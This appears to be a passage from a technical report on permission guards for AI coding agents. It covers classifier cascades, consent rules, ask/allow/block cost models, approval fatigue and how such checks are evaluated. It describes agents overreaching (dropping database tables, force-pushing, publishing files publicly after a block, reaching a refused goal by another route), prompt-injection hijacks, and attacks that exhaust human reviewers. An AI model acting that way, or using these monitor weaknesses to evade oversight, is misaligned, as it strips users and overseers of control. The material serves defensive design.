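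A classifier that reads commands can also misjudge harm when a command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed what the user had requested. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a command for updating a database also dropped three of its tables.

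The system in the paper runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, and gives the approver a short report of what changed. In the first case, the report showed a comment in place of the source code. In the second, it showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver blocked both commands. The agent then completed both tasks safely, by copying the project files itself in the first case, and by backing up the database and running only the update script in the second.

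These cases reverse the problem with the branches. The users had clearly authorised the commands, but not the effects, because they didn't know about them. A report of the effects helps the guard identify what needs consent, but the guard still has to find that consent in the conversation.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the organisation.

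| | False positive rate, real calls | Miss rate, real overreach | Miss rate, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoned review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were acceptable, the second stage reduced needless blocks from about 850 to about 40. It also raised the number of missed cases of real overreach from three or four to about nine.

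This exchange follows from the way the stages connect. The second stage examines only what the first one flags, so the layer blocks an action only if both stages would block it. Adding the second stage can therefore release actions but never block new ones. False positives can only fall and misses can only rise:

final false positive rate = 8.5% × share of false alarms that the review upholds

final catch rate = 93.4% × share of correct flags that the review upholds

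Anthropic's figures imply that the review allowed about 95 per cent of the acceptable actions the filter had flagged and 11 per cent of the overreaching ones.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common overreach is. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 calls overreach, a figure invented for illustration. The filter alone would stop about 19 of them, along with about 848 acceptable calls. With the review, the layer would stop about 17 of them and about 40 acceptable calls. The review would therefore prevent about 800 needless blocks but let through about two more overreaching calls. That may be reasonable for a project with good backups, but not for a company's live database.

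A layer could instead send the review the actions that the filter allowed. An action would then run only if both stages allowed it, so the review could only reduce misses and add false positives. But the review, which is the slower stage, would have to examine more than nine calls in ten. In Anthropic's arrangement, it examines fewer than one in ten, which is the main way a cascade saves work.

It makes sense for the filter to flag too much, because the review can correct a false alarm, but nothing later in the cascade can stop a bad action that the filter allows. Most of the remaining misses occur at the review stage. The filter missed only 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions, while the review released about another 10 per cent of all overreaching actions after the filter had flagged them.

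### Recognising the danger but misjudging the consent

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. But it had wrongly concluded that the user consented. In one session, it took "Clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, though the user had mentioned only the PR, or pull request, which is a set of proposed changes awaiting review. In other sessions, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one.

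The reasoned review is perhaps especially prone to this mistake because careful reasoning can produce arguments for allowing an action as well as for blocking it. Users nearly always say something related to the action, since they asked for the work, so the classifier has to decide whether their words cover the action's full effects. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower, but the type of mistake is still informative.

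The current version has more explicit rules for reading consent. Anthropic's configuration guide gives four levels of precedence:

1. Hard blocks always apply, even if the user explicitly asked for the action.
2. Soft blocks apply unless an exception or the user's explicit intent overrides them.
3. Exceptions override the soft blocks they match.
4. Explicit intent overrides any remaining soft block, provided that the user's message directly describes the exact action.

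Under these rules, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. The user has to name the detail that makes the action dangerous, in this case the branch, so a general statement such as "you can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action, not similar ones later. A hard block prevents the agent from sending private data outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

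Restrictions need less precision than permissions. If the programmer says "don't push", the classifier should block every push until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it no longer applies. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check, and in a long session Claude Code may condense older messages and lose the restriction. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a rule that blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

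Under these rules, the classifier has to determine only what the user said, not what she meant. That should make its task easier, but it leaves the user more responsible for spelling out what she wants to allow. A programmer who doesn't know that the clean-up requires a force-push can't name it in advance, so she will find out only when auto mode blocks it.

### Tracing where a value came from

Another way to judge authorisation is to trace the details of an action to their source. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that records whether each argument of a tool call came from the user's request, from a trusted source such as the user's contacts, or from an untrusted one such as an incoming email. The guard has three layers, and each later layer examines only what the earlier ones couldn't settle.

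Suppose a user writes "pay the bill from bills.txt", and the file contains an account number that the system has never encountered.

| Layer | What it reads | What it can decide | Result for the new account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural check | The order of the tool calls and the source of each argument | Allow, block or pass on | Pass on, because the number came from an untrusted file |
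| List of known values | Recipients, accounts and similar details from earlier legitimate runs | Allow or pass on | Pass on, because the number isn't on the list |
| Model judge | The request, the proposed call, the sources, recent calls and short excerpts from untrusted text | Allow or block | Allow, if the number is part of the bill itself |

The structural check is a small statistical model that Sequeira and colleagues trained on records of legitimate and hijacked runs. It estimates the probability that a call is malicious, allows the call below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards and refers anything in between for further checking. Since it never reads the text of an email or file, the wording of a planted instruction can't influence it. Anthropic's filter can only allow an action or refer it to the next stage, but this check can also block one outright, so a false alarm can stop a legitimate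 action without further review.

Knowing where a value came from is useful when the same value can be legitimate or malicious. In one set of office tasks, some users ask the agent to email a colleague called Lily White. In another task, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but a planted instruction tells the agent to email her. A list of approved addresses would either allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry records that in the second case her address came from a tool result, and the judge finds nothing in the user's request about emailing anyone.

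Sequeira and colleagues replayed 5,380 recorded runs of seven simulated agents. The guard let 96.4 per cent of the legitimate runs finish and stopped 96.8 per cent of the attacks. The structural check settled 96.1 per cent of the decisions, the list 0.8 per cent and the judge 3.1 per cent. The first two rates are for whole benchmark runs, whereas Anthropic's are for single actions, most of them by real users, so the two sets aren't comparable.

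Without the earlier layers, the judge examined every action and performed about as well as the full system, letting 98.0 per cent of the legitimate runs finish and stopping 95.4 per cent of the attacks. On this benchmark, then, the earlier layers helped mainly by making the judge unnecessary for most actions. They may also make the system more robust, since the same judge let only 82.0 per cent of the legitimate runs finish and stopped only 75.5 per cent of the attacks when it had a basic prompt instead of a carefully tuned one.

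The structural check also depends on how people phrase their requests. Many requests in the benchmark that Sequeira and colleagues built state an important detail, such as the account to pay. In the two older benchmarks it was based on, users usually rely on a file to supply such details. On those older tasks, the trained system still stopped 90.9 per cent of the attacks but let only 64.4 per cent of the legitimate runs finish. A guard trained on how one group of users works could therefore obstruct people who delegate more.

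The records of where each value came from are also imperfect because the agent's own model produces them. The guard checks some of them, for example by searching for a value in the text it supposedly came from, but this reduces the guard's reliance on the agent without eliminating it.

Sequeira and colleagues designed their guard to stop hijacked agents, and they exclude ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several bills. The branch request is one of these. Nobody attacked the agent, and the guard can trace the branch names to the server, but that doesn't show whether the programmer wanted those branches deleted.

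### Adding a third answer

A guard that can only allow or block has no good response when an action would be acceptable with the user's consent but it is unclear whether the user has consented. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a small model that chooses between executing the action, asking the user and refusing. The model gives a reason for its decision and, when it asks, writes the question. It reads the task, the proposed action, the earlier actions with their results, and sometimes a short profile of the user's preferences. It therefore has evidence that auto mode withholds from its classifier, but it is also more exposed to text that the user didn't write.

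Chen and colleagues separate harm from missing authorisation through a list of fourteen situations, which they used to label the training data. Four lead to execution, such as a plain read or a small, contained change. Five lead to refusal whatever the user wants, including leaking internal data, destroying audit records and stealing credentials. The other five lead to a question:

| Reason to ask | Example |
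|---|---|
| A necessary detail is missing | The agent is about to share a file, but nobody has said with whom |
| The authority is unclear | The user says that a colleague approved the deletion |
| The action is irreversible and has a large effect | The agent is about to disable somebody's account |
| The target is ambiguous | The user has two jobs in the queue and wrote "my job" |
| Nobody has checked the current state | The agent assumes that a job is still waiting |

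The branch deletion would probably count as ambiguous. The third reason differs from Anthropic's approach because Chen and colleagues want a final confirmation even when the user appears to have authorised the action, whereas auto mode would let an explicit request override a soft block without asking again. The extra confirmation protects users who didn't realise what they were requesting, but annoys those who did.

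An adjustable threshold determines how readily the guard asks. The model assigns a probability to each of the three answers, written here as p(execute), p(ask) and p(refuse). If refusal is the most probable, the guard refuses. Otherwise, it calculates

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

and executes the action only if q is at least as high as the threshold. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.10 for refusing. Then q is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. With the threshold of 0.68 that Chen and colleagues used in their main test, the guard would ask. With a threshold of 0.5, it would execute. Changing the threshold never turns a refusal into permission, and it doesn't require retraining.

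The guard agreed with the labels on 91.0 per cent of 1,436 test actions. It asked about 5.1 per cent of the actions that it should have executed and executed 5.0 per cent of those that it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, with instructions but no training for this task, agreed with the labels on 72.7 per cent of the actions, and its rates for the same two errors were 13.5 and 14.8 per cent.

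The comparison favours the trained model because it learned from thousands of examples with the same kind of labels. Two language models assigned these labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. The 91.0 per cent measures agreement with the researchers' judgement of when to ask, and the users whose consent was in question were fictional. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.68 using the test results, although one chosen on separate data worked about as well.

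On an email service absent from the training data, agreement fell to 85.4 per cent, compared with 80.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The guard's main weakness there was asking too often. It asked about 16.5 per cent of the actions it should have executed, while the share it wrongly executed without asking rose only to 7.7 per cent.

Users can give some consent in advance through their profile. One person may want to confirm every irreversible change, while another has already approved routine ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of cases that differed only in an added profile, which changed the correct answer. The guard was right in 88.4 per cent of cases without the profile and 87.0 per cent with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5 to 56.5 per cent.

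Standing consent can also go out of date. In a separate test of 100 cases that depended on the profile, the guard was right in 87 per cent with a clear profile and 81 per cent with one containing conflicting or outdated permissions. With the latter, it executed 12 per cent of the actions it should have asked about, roughly twice the share with a clear profile.

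## Choosing to allow, ask or block

Safety Sentry's threshold of 0.68 gave the fewest errors on one set of test actions, counting both needless questions and questions it should have asked but didn't. A company may need a different threshold, because some mistakes matter more than others. Wrongly blocking a search wastes a few seconds, while wrongly allowing a deletion can destroy a month's work. A layer that estimates the danger of an action therefore also needs to estimate how much each kind of mistake would matter.

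### Comparing the costs

Suppose a check gives an action a probability p of being harmful. H is the cost if a harmful action runs, B is the cost of blocking an acceptable one, and c is the cost of interrupting a person to ask. The person stops a harmful action with probability h and, for now, never refuses a good one. The average costs are then:

- allowing: pH
- blocking: (1 − p)B
- asking: c + p(1 − h)H

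This resembles the calculation for clarifying questions, except that the person now has to notice a danger rather than supply missing information. The table uses invented values of p = 0.02, H = 500, B = 20 and c = 1.

| Response | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.02 × 500 | 10 |
| Block | 0.98 × 20 | 19.6 |
| Ask, h = 0.9 | 1 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 500 | 2 |
| Ask, h = 0.136 | 1 + 0.02 × 0.864 × 500 | 9.64 |
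| Ask, h = 0.05 | 1 + 0.02 × 0.95 × 500 | 10.5 |

Asking is by far the best response when the approver is attentive. With an inattentive approver, it can be worse than allowing the action, because the interruption does more harm than it prevents. Here the two are equally good when h is c/(pH), or 0.1. Assuming that people never refuse good actions also makes asking look better than it is. If the person refused 3 per cent of them, asking would be about 0.6 worse, enough to make it worse than allowing when h is 0.136.

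The same formulas show which response is cheapest for other values of p.

| Chance of stopping a harmful action | Allow if p is | Ask if p is | Block if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.9 | below 0.2% | 0.2% to 27% | above 27% |
| h = 0.136 | below 1.5% | 1.5% to 4.2% | above 4.2% |
| h = 0.05 | below 3.8% | never | above 3.8% |

As h falls, the range in which asking is best shrinks and then disappears. A layer with a very inattentive approver would do better to decide everything itself.

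When the stakes are high enough, blocking is better than asking. If H were 50,000, the expected loss would be 1,000 from allowing and 101 from asking even the attentive approver, but it would stay at 19.6 from blocking. For such an action, the layer should block the agent and leave the person to do the work herself, with a backup and as much time as she needs.

All of this depends on p, and reviewers may disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers judging 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be difficult. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but an organisation should expect to settle such differences before it sets a threshold.

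### How often people stop a harmful action

The value of 0.136 for h comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

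The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). Testers stopped about 17 per cent of commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is the pattern we would expect from approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they must approve many prompts.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those.

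The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. A developer protecting her company's database might be much more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent comes from comparing different people at different points, not from following the same people as they tire. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many safe ones the testers or auto mode would have stopped.

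Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This difference supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

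People did much better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Yan's figures imply that the first group stopped about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with about 54 per cent for automated review and 40 per cent for rules written in advance. With h at 0.6, asking would cost 5 in the invented example, half as much as allowing.

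Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's participants had just practised judging examples, they saw at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a session that could include dozens of prompts. A realistic value of h therefore has to come from people doing similar work, with harmful actions about as rare as they will be in use.

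The results for the third group suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. These participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but let more overreach through. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran when asked, and their "allow" rules let through the other 15. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't isolate the cause. Perhaps people examined prompts less critically because they thought their own rules had already done some of the checking.

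### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive person may lack the information needed to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

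*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the missing information is sometimes outside the action itself. Suppose an agent asks to email a two-page summary to a supplier. The request looks harmless unless the approver remembers that, ten steps earlier, the agent copied a rival supplier's prices into the summary. A useful prompt would mention the copied prices, so the layer has to track where the agent's material came from.

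Habit makes the problem worse. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. According to the paper, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. A layer that stops asking after 20 quick approvals could be basing that rule on prompts the user didn't read carefully.

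### When more questions make things worse

Every prompt may also make the next one less effective. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called the reviewer's capacity. Each review beyond that capacity lowers the reviewer's chance of stopping a harmful action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. The table shows the results for the 125 actions, 83 of which a person should have reviewed or stopped.

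| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard asks too rarely, it allows dangerous actions itself, but if it asks too often, the reviewer becomes too tired to notice them. Turan built this decline in attention into the model, so the simulation shows what fatigue would imply but not how quickly real people tire. The high failure rates also reflect a weak guard and deliberately difficult actions.

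The simulation shows that c should include a prompt's effect on later prompts as well as the time it takes to answer. Once the reviewer is past capacity, one more prompt lowers h by 0.02 for every prompt that follows. With p at 0.02 and H at 500, this adds 0.2 to the cost of each later prompt, or 4 over 20 prompts, which is four times the cost of the interruption itself.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When Turan's guard asked about 88 per cent of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones gave the malicious action a 40 per cent chance of approval. When it asked about 26 per cent, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind also anticipate attacks designed to wear out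 human reviewers.

A system can ask less often if it limits the damage an action can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent. In the formula, the sandbox lowers H, so allowing becomes the response with the lowest expected loss. But this works only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

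### Asking about plans or single actions

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of single permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Together with the results of the tester study, this might suggest that a layer should ask users to approve plans and stop asking about commands.

The evidence of inattention comes from the planted commands, because the right answer to those was known. The rejection rates alone don't show inattention, since most commands are probably safe and a low rate may be correct. If 2 per cent of commands were harmful, a perfect approver would reject exactly 2 per cent.

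A high rejection rate also doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans. In the interface that Anthropic documents, users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which prompts them to request changes. A user might choose it because they prefer a different software library or want the work done in another order. Nobody planted dangerous plans to measure how many users would notice them, so the value of h for plans is unknown.

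The difference does suggest that users engage with plans and don't click through every dialogue. Users also see a plan before the work starts, when changing direction is easy, and its wording is closer to their goal than a shell command is. This makes it a good place to ask about aims and scope. For example, a plan for the branch clean-up could specify whether the clean-up includes the shared server.

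A command can go beyond the plan the user approved. In Claude Code, one way to approve a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so the user may not see the command before it runs. The action guard still has to check the command, and approval of the plan should count as consent only to what the plan describes.

According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers both a simple yes-or-no confirmation and a "return of control", which lets a person change the details of an action or add missing information before it runs. With return of control, the programmer could remove a colleague's branch from the list and approve the rest.

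### Blocking with a reason

Blocking does less harm if the agent can find another way to do the work. When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic says a false positive usually requires a single retry. If that lowers B in the invented example from 20 to 2, the expected loss from blocking is 1.96, slightly less than from asking even the attentive approver.

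Blocking an action without asking the user works best when the agent has a safer way to do the task. In one case inside the company, an agent had to set up read-only access to billing records and chose a role with full administrative control. After a block, the agent could request a role with fewer permissions. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next, which is better when the agent has no acceptable alternative.

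Retries also give the guard more chances to make a mistake. Auto mode missed 17 per cent of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's test. If an agent tried three harmful actions and the guard had an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk still grows with the number of tries.

*Let the Agent Do It?* observes that when an agent looks for another route after a refusal, this can feel like overreach if the user objected to the aim and not just to the particular permission. Suppose the programmer refuses to let the agent delete a branch because she still needs it. If the agent then deletes it through the server's web page, it hasn't used the permission she refused, but she still loses the branch. The reason for a block should therefore specify whether the agent may pursue the same result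 in another way.

### Handing over to a person, or stopping

To limit retries, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code asks the user about the next action. If she approves it, auto mode resumes. According to Anthropic, users can't change these limits.

The limits should rarely interrupt ordinary work. At a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, about 5,000 acceptable actions would produce 20 false alarms. But false alarms are likely to cluster. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks happen mainly because the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. For example, it may not recognise a company server. The handover is useful because a person can often supply that information.

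A hijacked agent that keeps attempting something harmful will reach the same limits. The user then has to decide whether to allow the kind of action that the classifier has just blocked three times, and a careless approval would let it run. Listing the earlier blocks and the reasons for them in the prompt should make careless approval less likely.

In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An agent that continues can still do useful work, but a misdirected one can also make further attempts. Continuing therefore makes more sense for a job confined to a test environment than for one that can change a live system.

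### When the check gives no answer

The cost comparison needs a verdict from the check, but the check may not return one if it is overloaded, disconnected or unable to read the request. A layer fails open if it lets the action run without a verdict, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Claude Code's hooks usually fail open, while its auto mode mostly fails closed.

Failing closed often does little harm because most outages are short. If an action can run a minute later, only a minute is lost, which is a much smaller loss than B. Failing open exposes the user to every harmful action that the check would have stopped. It also gives attackers a reason to break the check, after which p would be much higher than usual. Failing open may still be sensible for a check on something minor, such as the format of a file name.

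Anthropic uses different responses for different failures:

| Failure | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier is temporarily unavailable | Doesn't run the action; the agent can retry it after a few seconds or do read-only work |
| The conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request | Asks the user, or doesn't run the action if nobody is there to answer |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | Denies the action and tells the agent to move on to other tasks |
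| The servers give no verdict for ten responses in a row | Ends the agent's turn |

In the third case, Claude Code also tells the agent that the denial isn't a judgement that the action is unsafe, and doesn't count it towards the limits of three and 20. An agent should look for another approach if its action is unsafe, but may only need to wait if nobody has checked it. If the message were the same in both cases, the agent might replace a good action that hadn't been checked with a worse one.

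Asking a person when the check fails is a compromise between failing open and failing closed. Yan's prototype does this if its classifier breaks down, returns an invalid answer or has low confidence. This suits occasional failures, but during a long outage a person has to review every action the classifier would have handled, and tires just when there is no other protection. The fallback also doesn't help when the classifier is confidently wrong.

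A layer can fail open without the user noticing. Lupascu and Lupascu's ElephantBroker scans text for attacks and private data in six tiers, some of which need separate software libraries. If a library is missing, the system skips the tier that needs it, runs the others and logs a warning. An administrator who doesn't read the log could believe all six tiers are working.

### Levels for different types of action

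An organisation can decide some cases in advance by the type of action. ElephantBroker sorts actions into ten categories, including financial transactions, communication, access to data and changes to code. Each category has one of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | The action runs |
| Inform | The action runs and the system logs it for later review |
| Approve first | The action waits for a person with enough authority |
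| Hard stop | The action never runs |

Other checks then examine the action, and the system applies the stricter result. Suppose a coding agent tries to release new software to customers. The checks find nothing wrong, but the level for code changes in the live system is "approve first", so a technical lead must approve the release. If a rule forbids releases during a freeze, the system blocks the action and the lead can't override it. The same profile never allows financial transactions.

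These levels are useful when p is hard to estimate but the possible harm is obvious. A classifier that wrongly labels a payment safe can't lower its level. The weakness of these levels is that one category can contain very different actions. If every change to the live system needs approval, correcting a spelling mistake triggers the same approval prompt as replacing the customer database, and each prompt uses some of the approver's attention.

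The checks in ElephantBroker can also issue a warning, which allows the action but adds the relevant rule to the agent's instructions. Three warnings within five turns make the checks stricter. A warning barely slows or restricts the agent, but it works only if the model follows it. Lupascu and Lupascu put compliance at about 95 per cent, but their validation consists of software tests. These show that blocked calls don't run, but they don't measure how often a model heeds a warning.

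A guard can have a different threshold for each service and still assess each action separately. Chen and colleagues tried this with Safety Sentry, which asks for approval more often when its threshold is higher. The threshold that produced the fewest needless and missing questions combined was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a system that tracks support requests. This count gives both kinds of error equal weight. A company that expects a leaked password to do hundreds of times as much harm as an interruption should choose a threshold above 0.78 for its password manager, if its approvers read the questions. Chen and colleagues didn't test the guard with human approvers, so their results don't show how many questions people would answer carefully.

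## Measuring how often the checks are wrong

To choose a threshold sensibly, a company has to know how often the check errs at that setting. It can find out with a test in five steps:

1. Decide whether one case is a claim, an action or a whole task.
2. Collect ordinary cases as well as bad ones.
3. Label every case independently of the check.
4. Run the same cases with no layer and with a simpler layer.
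5. Report the share of tasks the agent completes beside the false positive rate and the miss rate.

### What counts as one case

A guard's false positive rate depends on whether it is measured per action or per job. Suppose an agent does ten jobs of ten acceptable actions each, and a guard wrongly blocks two actions in different jobs. Its false positive rate is 2 per cent per action and 20 per cent per job. A buyer therefore can't compare one guard's rate per action with another's rate per job.

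An action guard decides before each tool call, so the natural unit for measuring its errors is usually the single action, but some harm builds up over several actions. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each action looks routine. They therefore mark the first action that would do harm in each task and measure whether the guard intervenes before it. Their guard did so in 96.3 per cent of the unsafe long tasks. A guard that stopped every task at the start would score even higher, so the figure means little without a measure of useful work. In a separate test with running agents, the paper reports a safety rate of 72.92 per cent and task utility of 90.38 per cent.

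The choice of unit can also change which guard scores higher. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, compared several guards on finished tasks and on single actions. AgentDoG judged 74.1 per cent of the finished tasks correctly on average, but only 52.5 per cent of the actions. TS-Guard judged 71.5 per cent of the tasks and 84.0 per cent of the actions correctly. The tasks and actions came from different benchmarks, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, a team that needs to stop actions before they run shouldn't pick a guard by its score on finished tasks.

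### Collecting and labelling the cases

Ordinary cases should come from the work the guard will check. Anthropic used 10,000 tool calls by its own employees to measure auto mode's false positive rate. Bad cases are much harder to find. The 52 overreaching actions in the same test came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and if the classifier tends to miss those actions too, its true miss rate is higher than the measured 17 per cent.

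Developers can invent as many bad cases as they like, but invented cases may be too easy to recognise. If every bad case contains a delete command and no ordinary case does, a guard can get a perfect score by blocking the word "delete". The data generator in *StepGuard* avoids this by producing tasks that are identical up to one action, which is unsafe in one version and safe in the others. It also adds harmless tasks that use the same tools. *StepGuard* uses these tasks for training, but the same design suits a test. For the branch clean-up, both versions would contain the same request and list of branches, and the agent would delete a local copy in one and a colleague's branch in the other.

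Harmless test cases need as much care as harmful ones. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a guard wrongly flagged 10 of 220 harmless messages that resembled instructions and none of 220 plain ones. The false positive rate was 4.5 per cent on the first set and zero on the second, and would have been 2.3 per cent on an equal mixture. To predict the rate in use, a company would have to know how often its users write messages that look like instructions. Testing with real software can also expose gaps in a test set. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that stops people from reaching data in web applications without permission. When its developers used a real browser, they encountered parts of the applications that their invented requests had missed.

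If the labels come from the guard's own rules, the test can't reveal a fault in those rules. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng and colleagues wrote a separate program to judge from the database log whether each completed action was safe. For the hazards the guard's rules covered, this program always agreed with a score based on those rules. It also marked as unsafe the five hazards that the rules left out and the guard let through, all of which the guard's own rules would have counted as successes. The two programs were only partly independent, since the same researchers developed both for the same tasks.

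A developer needs one set of tasks to choose a check's threshold and another to measure both of its error rates. Lin and colleagues set their threshold using only safe tasks. With 1,000 safe tasks, a developer who accepts false alarms on 2 per cent of them can place the threshold so that only 20 score above it.

### Comparing the layer with no layer and with a simpler one

A low rate of harm may be due to the model rather than the layer around it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack coding agents with planted instructions. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09 per cent even without auto mode or any approval prompts, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

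The same attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it had full access, and 5.83 per cent of the time with Codex's automatic review. Automatic review therefore reduced successful attacks by about 69 per cent. Most of the difference between the two systems existed without either guard, so the guarded figures alone, zero with auto mode and 5.83 per cent with automatic review, do not show that auto mode was the better guard. Writing on his weblog, Simon Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. He described an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop.

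A comparison of a system with and without the layer should also measure how well the system does legitimate work. The guard in *StepGuard* reduced the average success rate of attacks on two benchmarks by 77.3 per cent, while the agents' average score on their ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points.

Comparing a guard with a simpler one shows whether its extra parts are useful. Maxwell ran several alternatives on the 60 live cases he used to test Epistemic Guard, the library that matches an agent's claims to signed receipts. His published rates imply these counts:

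| Check | Correct verdicts, of 60 | Unsupported replies caught, of 26 | Acceptable replies flagged, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Guard | 46 | 25 | 13 |
| Epistemic Guard without receipts | 35 | 25 | 24 |
| Word patterns with receipts | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Small entailment model | 48 | 14 | 0 |
| General model with 12 billion parameters | 48 | 26 | 12 |

The small entailment model gave more correct verdicts than Epistemic Guard but missed almost half of the unsupported replies. The word patterns caught none of the unsupported replies, yet were still right in more than half of the cases. The general model made slightly fewer errors of both kinds than Epistemic Guard.

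Because both systems judged the same replies, only their disagreements help show which is more accurate. On the live cases they disagreed 14 times, with Epistemic Guard right in 6 and the general model in 8, a difference that chance could easily produce. On the 250 fixed cases they disagreed 46 times, and Epistemic Guard was right in 31. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2.6 per cent of the time. A buyer who saw only the fixed-case results would think the specialised guard had a clear advantage.

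### How many flags are correct

Almost half of the cases in Maxwell's tests were bad, but in ordinary use the share is probably much lower. Suppose that 2 per cent of an agent's replies contain an unsupported statement, a figure invented for illustration. If b is that share, r the share of bad replies the guard catches and f its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

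The table applies the formula to 1,000 replies, of which 20 are bad.

| | Rates from the fixed test | Rates from the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 100 | 375 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 5% |
| The same share within the test itself | 90% | 66% |

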